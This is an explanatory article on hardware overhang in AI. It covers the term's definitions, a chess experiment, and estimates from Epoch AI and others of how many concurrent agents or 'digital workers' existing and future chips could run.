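# Hardware overhang in AI: what more compute would let existing systems do

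## What is a hardware overhang?

A hardware overhang is a gap between what AI software can do and the computing power available to run it. Forecasters first used the term for a future in which chips are plentiful but the software to make full use of them doesn't exist yet. Once that software is developed, a great many copies can run at once. In a newer sense of the term, capable software already exists, and more chips would let it do much more work.

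To illustrate the newer sense, suppose a company owns 100 AI chips, enough to run 500 copies of a model, each on its own task. That afternoon, it gains the use of 900 more chips of the same kind. Each copy is only as capable as before, but 5,000 can now work at the same time, so the company can take on ten times as many tasks. It can also use some of the copies as monitors, which continuously read what the others write or do and flag problems.

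Compute is the computing power of AI chips, or the number of operations they carry out. Developers use it mainly for training and inference. During training, chips repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question someone asks a chatbot. Training a large neural network takes orders of magnitude more compute than running one copy of it.

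A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units somewhat shorter than a word. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out a task over many steps. An instance is one running copy of a model, and many instances can share the same chips. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a chip with twice that peak speed counts as 2 H100e.

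### Chips that wait for software

*Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, defines the classic sense of the term. There is an overhang if enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software for them. If the owners of that hardware turned it over to AI, the first powerful system would probably have many copies almost at once, which might amplify the effect of human-level AI. AI Impacts also describes an alternative in which the software comes before the hardware to run it is cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive and stays rare.

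Under this definition, chips count toward the overhang only if someone can divert them. A chip adds nothing if its owner will not release it or if it has too little memory for the model.

The idea predates the definition. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised a talk that he and Carl Shulman had given the day before on what forecasters now call takeoff speed. This is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. They argued that the speed depends on which ingredient of AI arrives last.

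If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. Little will be left to run more copies, so later growth can be only as fast as people build new hardware. If software is the last requirement, hardware will keep improving for years past the level that human-level AI needs while researchers search for the missing ideas. Once they find them, they can immediately run many copies of the AI, or faster or larger versions. Sandberg concluded that someone optimistic about software should expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, while someone pessimistic about it should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

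The evidence behind the software case was loose. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved to match. Better hardware had helped in chess, computer vision and text processing, though better software often seemed to bring bigger jumps. Sandberg himself called the argument "pretty general" and "maybe not too deep". He was also writing before the boom in large neural networks, whose progress has depended heavily on compute.

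One difficulty with the classic picture is that computing power can partly make up for poor software. A developer with access to cheap chips should therefore already have been using them on weaker systems, and the surplus would be gone before the breakthrough came. Anyone who expects a large overhang needs to explain why the extra hardware was of so little use until the last idea was found. The method might not work at all until it is complete, for example, but that claim would itself need support.

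A related term, computing overhang, describes situations in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than earlier ones did. *Computing Overhang*, an entry in the wiki of the LessWrong forum, illustrates this with an example from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Computers solved a benchmark problem in production planning 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounts for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. According to the entry, AI probably has similar room for improvement, because the human brain is a product of natural selection and its algorithms are unlikely to be the most efficient possible.

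### A measurement from chess

Chess is one of the few fields in which anyone has tried to measure an overhang. An experiment published in August 2020 tested how well a modern chess program would have played on old machines. It used 1997 as the point of comparison, the year IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue had 30 nodes and 480 special-purpose chess chips. Its strength came from this hardware, since its algorithms were simple by today's standards.

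The experimenter took Stockfish 8, one of the strongest classical chess programs, which search through possible moves without a neural network. It played about 10,000 simulated games against slowed-down versions of itself and older programs. The experimenter mimicked older computers by capping the number of positions the program could search in a game, then used published speed benchmarks to work out which processor could have searched that many and when it was on sale.

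In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results against each other. The chess program Stockfish 8 played at Kasparov's level, about 2850, when limited to 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994, runs about 70 million. With the right program, a desktop computer could therefore have matched Kasparov in 1994, three years before a supercomputer did. At most, the overhang was slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute.

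Some corrections make the gap smaller. The experiment allowed the program a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486. Older processors also search only about half as many positions per nominal instruction as recent ones, a difference equivalent to perhaps eighteen months of hardware progress. A more carefully documented repeat in 2021 gave different numbers but a similar overall curve. It also showed steeply diminishing returns. At the top of the range, halving the compute lowered the program's rating by only 14 points, while chess programmers usually expect a drop of 70.

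The result may not extend far beyond chess. A classical chess program will run on almost any processor, only more slowly, but neural networks are harder to run on old hardware. The neural chess program Leela Chess Zero needed about twice the compute of Stockfish 8 to reach the same rating on an old Pentium, and a large network may be impractical to run on such a machine. If powerful AI depends on recent chips with a lot of fast memory, most of the world's older hardware does not belong in the count.

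The size of an overhang also depends on the problem. There was never an overhang in adding two binary numbers, because the first method a sensible person thinks of is already close to the best possible. The chess figure shows only that the programs of 1997 had a great deal of room for improvement. The experimenter suspected that future algorithms would also get two to three orders of magnitude more out of today's hardware, but that is an extrapolation from one board game.

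### Software that waits for chips

The company with 900 extra chips was in a state of compute-limited deployment, meaning that its existing models could do more useful work if there were more compute to run them. It did not need a better algorithm. Compute-limited deployment requires a model good enough to be worth running many times over and a backlog of worthwhile tasks. If the first 500 instances had already covered everything the company wanted done, the new chips would have stood idle.

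Newman (2026), in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, described the years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a shift from plenty to shortage. By his account, there was enormous unused potential before then. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, but the chips were also suited to training language models. Manufacturers could shift more capacity from other products. Vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had long been done on computers, where software could access it.

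This is a broader notion than AI Impacts'. Much of the slack was in the capacity to make chips, and AI companies have needed years to use it. Newman said the world's AI computing capacity had grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. He also gave a doubling time of seven months, which would imply growth closer to 200-fold, but either figure represents very fast growth.

Demand grew faster still, and Newman attributed this to agents. A person who types a question into a chatbot uses a little compute and then stops to read the answer. One instruction to an agent can keep it working for minutes or hours, and a software engineer may have many agents running at once, which together use more tokens in a day than a casual user does in a year. He cited tighter usage limits and rising rents for four-year-old H100 chips as signs of the shortage. He expected it to slow AI progress but not stop it,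 since companies are building new chip factories and better algorithms keep getting more out of each chip.

Newman used the word "overhang" only for the earlier period, when compute was plentiful. He called the later shortage a "crunch", which is how customers experience compute-limited deployment. One can still call this situation an overhang, but of unused model ability rather than unused compute.

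### Why some authors would drop the word

By 2023 the term had so many meanings that Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, asked people to avoid it or define it each time. He had asked friends what it meant and got several answers. The most common was that an overhang exists if there is already enough hardware for human-level AI. Stein-Perlman thought this definition was useless because, with arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough to train such a system. A claim that there is enough hardware is therefore meaningful only for a given level of algorithms.

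If there had to be one official definition, he preferred a different one: a compute overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This definition suits debates about pausing AI development, where the worry is that compute accumulates while developers wait. It has little to do with running many copies of a finished system. One commenter objected that it also leaves out the context in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence*, which was how abruptly AI would advance after reaching human level.

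The same commenter proposed distinguishing between overhangs before and after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. A pre-AGI overhang exists if someone could invent an algorithm that leads to AGI before developers have scaled training runs to the largest attainable size. A post-AGI overhang is how much more intelligence a better design could get from the compute that produced the first AGI. Another commenter listed seven things he had used the word "overhang" to mean, including the chance that a small group far from the leading laboratories makes a breakthrough.

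One entry on that list concerns finished models. Training takes far more compute than running a single instance, so a developer that has just finished a large training run has enough chips to run a great many instances of the model. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog recalled that people used to mean this by "overhang", and thought the usage had become less common. A single training run could give whoever holds the model large-scale access to a capability that nobody had before. The commenter nevertheless doubted that small changes in the ratio of training to running costs matter much for decisions, and considered the absolute cost of inference more important.

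### One formula for both senses

Most of these meanings describe a change in the number of instances that somebody can run. That number follows from four quantities:

instances = compute available × share given to inference × utilisation ÷ compute per instance

Compute available is the total peak speed of the chips, in H100e. The share given to inference is what remains after training and experiment compute, which researchers use for trial training runs and tests. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips deliver in practice. Compute per instance is the rate of computation that one running copy needs, also in H100e.

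In this example with invented figures, the company from the beginning has 100 H100e, uses half of them for inference, and gets 20% of peak speed from that half, which leaves 10 H100e of delivered computation. If each instance needs 0.02 H100e, the company can run 10 ÷ 0.02 = 500 instances. The table changes one term at a time.

| What happens | Term that changes | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| The software for a new capability arrives and the chips are already there (classic hardware overhang) | Compute per instance, from no finite value to 0.02 H100e | 0 → 500 |
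| A better algorithm does the same work with a tenth of the compute (computing overhang) | Compute per instance, from 0.02 to 0.002 H100e | 500 → 5,000 |
| The company ends its training and experiments and runs finished models on all its chips | Share given to inference, from 50% to 100% | 500 → 1,000 |
| The company obtains 900 more chips (compute-limited deployment) | Compute available, from 100 to 1,000 H100e | 500 → 5,000 |

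In the classic sense of a hardware overhang, the denominator, compute per instance, changes. Before the software exists, no number of chips can run the capability, so there are no instances. Once the software exists, each instance needs a definite amount of compute, and the smaller that amount is relative to the compute already in place, the more the number of instances jumps. The share of compute given to inference may then rise too, as owners divert chips from other uses. In the alternative that AI Impacts described, one instance needs nearly all the compute that anyone can afford, so the new software yields only one copy or a handful. In the newer sense of an overhang, compute per instance stays the same and the numerator, the compute available for inference, grows.

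A tenfold change in any of the four terms has the same effect, but not every term can change that much. The company already gives half its chips to inference, so reallocation can at most double the number of instances. Perfect utilisation, which no real data centre achieves, would multiply the number by five. Larger gains have to come from more chips, which depend on chip makers and data centre builders, or from a lower compute requirement per instance, which depends on researchers and engineers.

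Compute per instance is also partly a matter of choice. It rises with the size of the model and the number of tokens each instance produces per second. It generally also rises with the context length, which is the number of tokens the model uses as input when it generates the next one. The same chips can therefore run many slow instances or fewer fast ones, which is the choice Sandberg meant when he spoke of many copies or fast or big versions.

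The amount of compute available depends on whose compute is being counted. Stein-Perlman argued that forecasts and decisions should rest on how much hardware a laboratory uses and how much it could use if it wanted to, rather than on the global supply. The difference is large for a single company, which cannot run any instances on chips that a competitor has under contract for the next three years, even though those chips are part of the world's compute.

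## How many agents could existing chips run?

The Nvidia Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 could run somewhere between 14 million and 570 million copies of a large open model generating text at once, depending mostly on context length. One rack has room for more than ten thousand short requests, but only about three hundred if the model must first read a very long history for each.

Both ends of the range come from a calculation that the research group Epoch AI published in May 2026. The hard part is estimating the compute each instance needs, which depends on how chips serve a model.

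### Reading, writing and storing

A model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, the chips process the whole input in parallel. During decode, they write the output one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so writing 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps, however many chips are free. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) identifies this as one of two basic constraints on generating text. A company that adds chips can therefore easily run more agents, but it can speed up a single agent much less.

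Running an agent also takes memory. For every token in the context, the chips store intermediate results called keys and values, so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text at each step. This store, the KV cache, grows in proportion to the length of the text, and in long sessions it fills most of the chips' fast memory.

The time each stage takes depends on a chip's arithmetic speed, the number of operations it can carry out per second, and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can travel from the fast memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. In prefill, the chips fetch the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) once and apply them to thousands of input tokens, so arithmetic speed is the limit. In decode, they must fetch the weights again for every token, along with the KV cache. Each pass involves little arithmetic, so memory bandwidth is the limit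 and the arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time.

Operators reduce this waste by batching, which means serving many requests together. Once the chips have fetched the weights, they can use them to generate the next token for every request in the batch. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) calculates that, for a model's final layer, the chip time per token falls in inverse proportion to batch size until arithmetic becomes the limit, then stays flat. Batching does not spread the work of reading the KV cache in the same way, since each request has its own.

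### Epoch AI's calculation

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies this to Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index. The hardware is the 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Each rack links 72 chips, for a total of 3.4 million chips, or roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, which occupy 500 gigabytes (GB) at four bits each. It uses only 32 billion of them to generate each token, but different requests use different weights, so a busy rack has to fetch all the weights from memory at every step. At a GB200 rack's peak bandwidth of 576 terabytes (TB) a second, fetching them takes 0.87 milliseconds.

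In the basic case, each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. For a batch of B requests, the rack needs:

arithmetic: 1.5 ms × B

data movement: 869 ms + 0.5 ms × B

Each request needs 1 ms of arithmetic to read the input and 0.5 ms to write the output. Almost all of the 869 ms is the time to fetch the weights 1,000 times, which the whole batch shares. The last term is the time to fetch each request's own KV cache, about 0.28 GB, at every step. A rack can process the input of new requests while it waits for data on old ones, so the total time is the longer of the arithmetic time and the fetching time. The two are equal at 869 requests.

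The next table gives the output of one rack at several batch sizes under these formulas, before any allowance for losses.

| Requests in the batch | Total output, tokens per second | Speed of each request, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 667,000 | 767 |
| 5,000 | 667,000 | 133 |
| 19,000 | 667,000 | 35 |

Total output rises with batch size up to 869 requests. Beyond that, it stays the same and each request gets a smaller share. Epoch AI took 35 tokens per second, including the time the model spends reading the input, as a rough minimum for users to find the service acceptable.

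Real racks fall short of these figures. To find out by how much, Epoch AI compared its model with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. The measurements came from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic and 30% of their peak bandwidth, plus a 5 ms delay at each step. Epoch AI also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass. Together, these adjustments lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack from a little over 600,000 tokens per second to 400,000, close to the 65% ratio expected if arithmetic is the limit.

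This calibration is the weakest part of the calculation. Before the correction, the model overestimated the measured runs by a factor of five on average. It was more accurate for high-output runs, which are the relevant ones here, but even the largest Kimi run used far less hardware than a full rack.

Epoch AI then added up the racks for three input lengths. Dividing each total by 35 gives the number of concurrent streams, meaning copies of the model handling a request at a given moment.

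| Input and output per request, tokens | Output of all racks, tokens per second | Concurrent streams | Streams per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 170 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 14 million | 4 |

The middle row corresponds to an average request from a coding agent, and the bottom row to a long coding session. An input 16 times as long cuts the output by a factor of 40. The chips have 16 times as many tokens to process, and each takes more arithmetic because the model relates it to all the tokens before it.

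### From streams to agents

Epoch AI treated every request as a single turn, in which the model reads the whole input from scratch and replies. An agent takes many turns, and most of its growing history is already in the KV cache from the turn before. The bottom row is therefore probably too low for agents.

The size of the error depends on how much of the input the cache can supply. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) measured this for SemiAnalysis by replaying recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on various chips. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model of 1.6 trillion weights, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. In two of the runs, on different Nvidia servers, more than 90% of the input came from the cache.

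If all of a 128,000-token context were in the cache, Epoch AI's efficiency figures would allow nearly three times as many streams. At 35 tokens per second, each step can take up to 28.6 ms. The fixed delay takes 5 ms and fetching the weights takes 2.9 ms, which leaves 20.7 ms. In that time, a rack running at 30% of peak bandwidth can fetch about 3.6 TB. Each stream's cache is about 4.5 GB, so one rack can serve some 800 streams, and all 48,000 racks can serve nearly 40 million. This rough correction leaves out speculative decoding and the small part of the input that is new at each turn.

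Chips can support more agents than streams, because an agent stops writing while it waits for a test to run or a web page to load. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* lists these pauses among the features that distinguish agent sessions from ordinary requests. If agents spent half their time waiting for tools, the same chips could support twice as many agents as streams.

A waiting agent still takes up memory. Its cache has to stay in fast memory or move to slower memory, from which the chips must fetch it back. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 sessions at once on a server with eight B300 chips, which just about filled its fast memory. Eight B200 chips, with a third less memory, handled 196 sessions but relied much more on slower memory. At those rates of 48 and about 25 sessions per chip, 1.5 million B300s and 1.9 million B200s would run about 120 million sessions. However,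 the two runs were meant to compare cache behaviour, not to find the most agents a server can support at an acceptable speed.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (June 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how many coding agents a system can run at once while meeting targets for speed and waiting time. It replays agents' work on real software repositories, in sessions of up to 200 turns, and doubles the number of agents until the system misses its targets, then narrows the count down. The benchmark tests DeepSeek V4 Pro at three service levels, with target speeds of 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second. Nvidia's Blackwell systems supported far more agents than its previous generation, and full racks did better than single servers, both per chip and per unit of power. The benchmark does not yet test the ordinary processors that run an agent's tools, which could also limit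 the number of agents.

Several other adjustments apply to every row of the estimate:

- **Other chips.** The Blackwell racks are about 40% of the world's supply. If the rest were equally good at inference, the number of streams would be 2.5 times as high. It would probably rise by less, since older chips have less memory. In the AgentX tests, Nvidia's H200 could serve DeepSeek V4 Pro to a small number of agents but could not keep up with newer chips at high loads.
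- **Training and experiments.** The estimate gives every rack to inference, so any share kept back for other work lowers it in proportion.
- **Larger models.** Epoch AI guessed that Kimi K2.6 was significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cost 7.5 times as much per output token. Quilici and colleagues also tested Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and does not fit on a single B200 server at all.

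Some of these adjustments raise the estimate and others lower it, and none is known precisely. A reasonable central estimate is that the Blackwell racks could run tens of millions of agents with long histories at once, using a model of Kimi K2.6's size. The number would be several times lower for the largest models.

### Seven million digital workers

The number of streams doesn't measure how much work they do. In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. It compared the tokens that OpenAI's models process in a day with the tokens that correspond to a person's working day.

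Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many tokens OpenAI's chips could process a day. The first started with press reports about hardware, from which Epoch put OpenAI's total compute at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, of which 44%, or 480,000, went to inference. At a utilisation of between 5% and 30%, these chips would perform about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, probably needed between 100 billion and 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could process 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

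The other method started from usage. ChatGPT was handling about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding 25% for other companies' use of the model brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of 19 trillion.

A person's working day is harder to express in tokens, and Epoch AI again used two approaches. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may not accomplish as much as a human one, so the second approach used software tasks from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. On tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. An eight-hour day then takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI could deploy 2.4 to 24 million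 workers.

The combined approaches gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of the interval is about 750 times the bottom, so the estimate is better read as "probably millions" than as a precise count.

These digital workers can do only the tasks that AI can already do. Many jobs include some tasks that the model cannot do at all, and running more copies would not change that. Epoch AI stated explicitly that OpenAI could not take over the jobs of 7 million people. As models improve, the same number of digital workers will be able to do more of what people do.

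Estimates based on the human brain are far lower. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, then 10^25 operations a day could run only about 100,000 brains around the clock. Epoch AI described this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million digital workers, but the gap between those figures is about 60- to 70-fold. Part of the gap arises because the digital workers run for only eight hours a day. If the brains did the same, the compute would be enough for about 350,000 of them, a twentieth of 7 million.

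Much of the remaining difference comes from different assumptions about how much computation human-level work requires. GPT-5 writing at the speed of human thought would use roughly 3 trillion operations a second, hundreds of times fewer than the assumed figure for the brain. The token-based method counts the tasks a model can complete, regardless of how much computation a brain would use for them. This method is better for tasks that models already do. For tasks that they cannot yet do, it is unclear how many tokens a future model will need, and the brain is at least one working example. However, nobody knows precisely how many operations a second the brain performs. If the true number were 10^17, the same chips would support 3,500 workers.

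### How many tokens are in a day's work?

The digital-worker estimate depends heavily on the number of tokens in a working day, and by 2026 companies were using agents enough to provide a check on that number. Epoch AI collected figures for Meta and Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Most of these were input, and Epoch AI estimated the output at about 1 million tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly let some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6.

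All of these figures are well above 240,000. The Meta figure and the Opus figure for Apple both fall within the range of 0.8 to 8 million that Epoch AI derived from METR's tasks. Of Epoch AI's two estimates for OpenAI's hardware at the time, the lower one of 2.4 to 24 million workers therefore looks more realistic than the higher one of 80 million.

This check is rough. The Apple figure is a spending limit, not a record of use. Both figures are also tokens per employee, while the estimate depends on how many tokens agents use to finish one person's daily work. That number is a third of the per-employee figure if an engineer's agents do three people's work in a day, and twice the per-employee figure if they do half of one person's work.

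Some of the tokens also produced little of value. Fortune (2026) reported complaints about agents that call themselves repeatedly to make up for bad instructions, a practice one critic called "spending tokens on spending tokens." SemiAnalysis reported that employees at one company had agents do research for hours just to rise in an internal ranking of token use.

More controlled evidence comes from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, a study of eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as a model answering questions about code. One run could use 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. Runs that used more tokens were not more accurate, and accuracy was often highest at a moderate level of token use. On the same tasks, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5.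 A single conversion rate from tokens to working days will therefore be wrong for most models and most tasks, even if it is about right on average.

The answer also depends on which tokens one counts. In the AgentX sessions, the median request had about 200 times as much input as output. At that ratio, an agent would read about 50 million tokens while writing 240,000. Nearly all of the 50 million would come from the cache and need little new arithmetic, so counting them the same as newly processed tokens would greatly overstate the compute used.

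With these reservations, one can convert streams into workers. A stream that runs day and night at 35 tokens per second produces about 3 million tokens a day. If a working day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, the stream does between 0.4 and 4 days' work every 24 hours. One stream therefore does roughly the work of one digital worker, but this is a coincidence, because the stream's speed is unrelated to how people work.

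### The first human-level systems

Forecasters make the same kind of calculation for AGI, which does not yet exist. As a shortcut, they often assume that the developer switches the chips from its training run to inference, and they work out the chips' speed from the size and length of that run.

Suppose training a model takes 2 × 10^25 operations over 100 days, roughly the scale of public estimates for GPT-4. The chips must then deliver about 2.3 × 10^18 operations a second. If generating each token takes 10^12 operations, the same chips can produce 2.3 million tokens a second. At about 8 tokens a second, the speed Epoch AI used for human thought, they could run about 270,000 copies of the model at once. At the speed of a typist writing 50 words a minute, they could run about 2 million copies.

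The shortcut leaves out some practical differences between training and inference. Decoding usually achieves lower utilisation than training, which reduces the number of copies. A developer may also have many more chips than it used for the training run, or may be using half of its chips to train a successor.

A larger uncertainty is how much text the first AGI will have to generate to match a person. Many current models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If AGI reached human level only by generating 100 tokens for every one that a person "thinks", the 270,000 copies would do the work of 2,700 people. Published estimates of the initial AGI population range from around a hundred thousand to hundreds of millions, largely because of different assumptions about the size of future training runs and the cost per token.

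In Dean's (2025) *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, the leading AI company uses 6% of its compute to run AI researchers. That is enough for 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in the first quarter of 2027 and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second in the last quarter. The gain comes partly from more chips and partly from smaller models, which shrink from 10 trillion to 2 trillion weights over the year while becoming much more capable. Dean considered the inference calculation fairly well informed, but the growth over the year depends on the scenario's assumption that AI systems take over AI research in 2027.

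### More copies or faster copies

Operators can often run fewer copies to make each one faster. In the earlier table for a Blackwell rack, going from 19,000 requests at once to 869 makes each about 22 times faster without reducing total output. Any further increase in speed reduces total output, because each reading of the weights then serves fewer requests.

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off, including the time chips spend communicating with one another. For each cost per token, it finds the batch size and arrangement of chips that produce the fastest output. Splitting a language model across more chips leaves each chip with less data to fetch, but the chips have to exchange results at every step, and past a certain point this exchange takes more time than the split saves.

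Dean worked through two extreme cases for chips that don't exist yet but that he expected a leading company to have in 2027. Each chip would have 17.8 TB of memory and 720 TB a second of bandwidth, and 1,000 of them could do as much arithmetic as 100,000 H100s. The model in his calculation has 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 TB.

To run as many copies as possible, the company puts the whole model on every chip. After the weights and a reserve, each chip has 11 TB left for KV caches, enough for 440 copies with a context of 20,000 tokens each, so the 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies. At every step, a chip has to read the weights and all the caches, 16 TB in total. With a memory bandwidth of 720 TB per second, it can do this 45 times per second, so each copy generates 45 tokens per second.

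To run copies as fast as possible, the company spreads the model over ten chips and has them serve only ten copies. Each step now requires fetching about 5.3 TB, and the ten chips have a combined bandwidth of 7,200 TB a second, so they can do this about 1,350 times a second. There are 100 such groups, so the company has 1,000 copies. Dean did not use all 1,000 chips for one group, because communication between them would take too long.

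| | Many copies | Fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Speed of each, tokens per second | 45 | 1,350 |
| Total output, tokens per second | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

The fast copies are 30 times as fast, but there are only 1/440 as many of them, so total output drops by a factor of about 15. Dean expected companies to choose something in between.

Both speeds are probably too high, since he assumed full bandwidth and no communication delays. With the losses Epoch AI found on current hardware, 30% of peak bandwidth and 5 ms per step, the many copies would run at about 13 tokens per second and the fast ones at about 135. Speculative decoding could recover part of the difference, and better chips might have smaller losses. The fixed delay is the more serious obstacle to fast copies, because at 5 ms per step a model that writes one token per step cannot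 exceed 200 tokens per second, however few copies share the chips.

Whether many slow copies or fewer fast ones are better depends on the work. If solving a problem requires an agent to write a million tokens in sequence, it would take a little over six hours at 45 tokens per second and about twelve minutes at 1,350. A company that needed only that one answer would want the fast copies. If it had 440,000 unrelated problems of the same length, the slow copies would finish them all in those six hours, while the fast ones would need almost four days.

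## Is a new capability cheap or costly to run when it first appears?

A new capability can be cheap or expensive to run at first, depending on how the developer obtained it. If it came from a larger training run, the chips that trained the model can immediately run a great many copies of it. If the model succeeds only by reasoning for a very long time or making many attempts at each task, every use is expensive and few copies can run at first. Many recent models rely on both larger training runs and more computation per task. After a capability appears, the price of reaching the same level of performance usually falls quickly.

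### Training leaves room for many copies

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that copies of a human-level AI system would be cheap to run. He used a framework by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in which such a system takes far more computing power to develop than to run. Under Cotra's estimates, whoever creates the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, which is more than 1,000 times the number of people who work at Intel or Google.

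Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a lower figure in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Based on projected cluster sizes for about 2027, he expects the resources used to train a very powerful model could also run millions of instances of it.

A short derivation shows where such numbers come from. Let N be the number of weights in a model and D the number of tokens in its training text. To process one token, chips carry out about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or 2N in total. During training they must also work out how to adjust each weight, which takes roughly another 4N. Therefore:

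training budget: 6N × D operations

cost of generating one token: 2N operations

tokens the training budget could generate: 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

The size of the model cancels out. A larger model costs more to run, but its training budget was larger in the same proportion. (For a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, N counts only those.)

The compute used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens of text could generate 45 trillion tokens with that model. If a working day takes 1 million tokens, near the low end of the 0.8 to 8 million that Epoch AI derived from METR's tasks, that is 45 million workdays. If training took 100 days, the same chips would need another 100 days to generate those tokens, and would do as much work in that time as 450,000 people working every day.

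At 250 working days a year, 45 million workdays come to 180,000 years of work, still less than a thousandth of Karnofsky's several hundred million. The main reason for the gap is that Cotra's framework assumes a much larger training run for the first human-level system.

The derivation also leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers now add after training on text. In this stage, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. If it takes as much compute as the first stage, the total training compute could generate twice as many tokens. But reinforcement learning also tends to make models write more for each task, so a day's work takes more tokens.

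Lower utilisation during inference might halve the number of tokens, and long contexts can reduce it by more. In the AgentX sessions, agents read about 200 tokens for each one they wrote. Even if 95% of that input came from the cache, the chips would have to process ten new input tokens for every output token, and the 45 million workdays would fall to about 4 million. The reduction would be somewhat smaller in practice because chips process input more efficiently than they generate output, but the 2N estimate also leaves out the extra arithmetic that long contexts require.

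Even if all these corrections together reduced the result a hundredfold, the chips could still do the work of 4,500 people for 100 days. But the chips would have to be available, and a company that rented them and spent all its money on training could not run any copies until it raised more. With twice the money, it could pay for both the training and all the copies in the example.

### Paying for results at inference

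Inference scaling means getting better results by using more compute each time a model runs. The model might write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and submit the best one.

Longer tasks take AI more tokens, just as they take people more time, and this alone does not make AI less affordable. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research counts an improvement as inference scaling only if it comes from raising the AI's cost relative to what a person would cost for the same task.

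*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles.

Most new results are much cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) gives costs for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66, on the scale then in use, at $3.69 per task, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 for roughly a third of that price. Even $3.69 is far less than a specialist charges for an hour.

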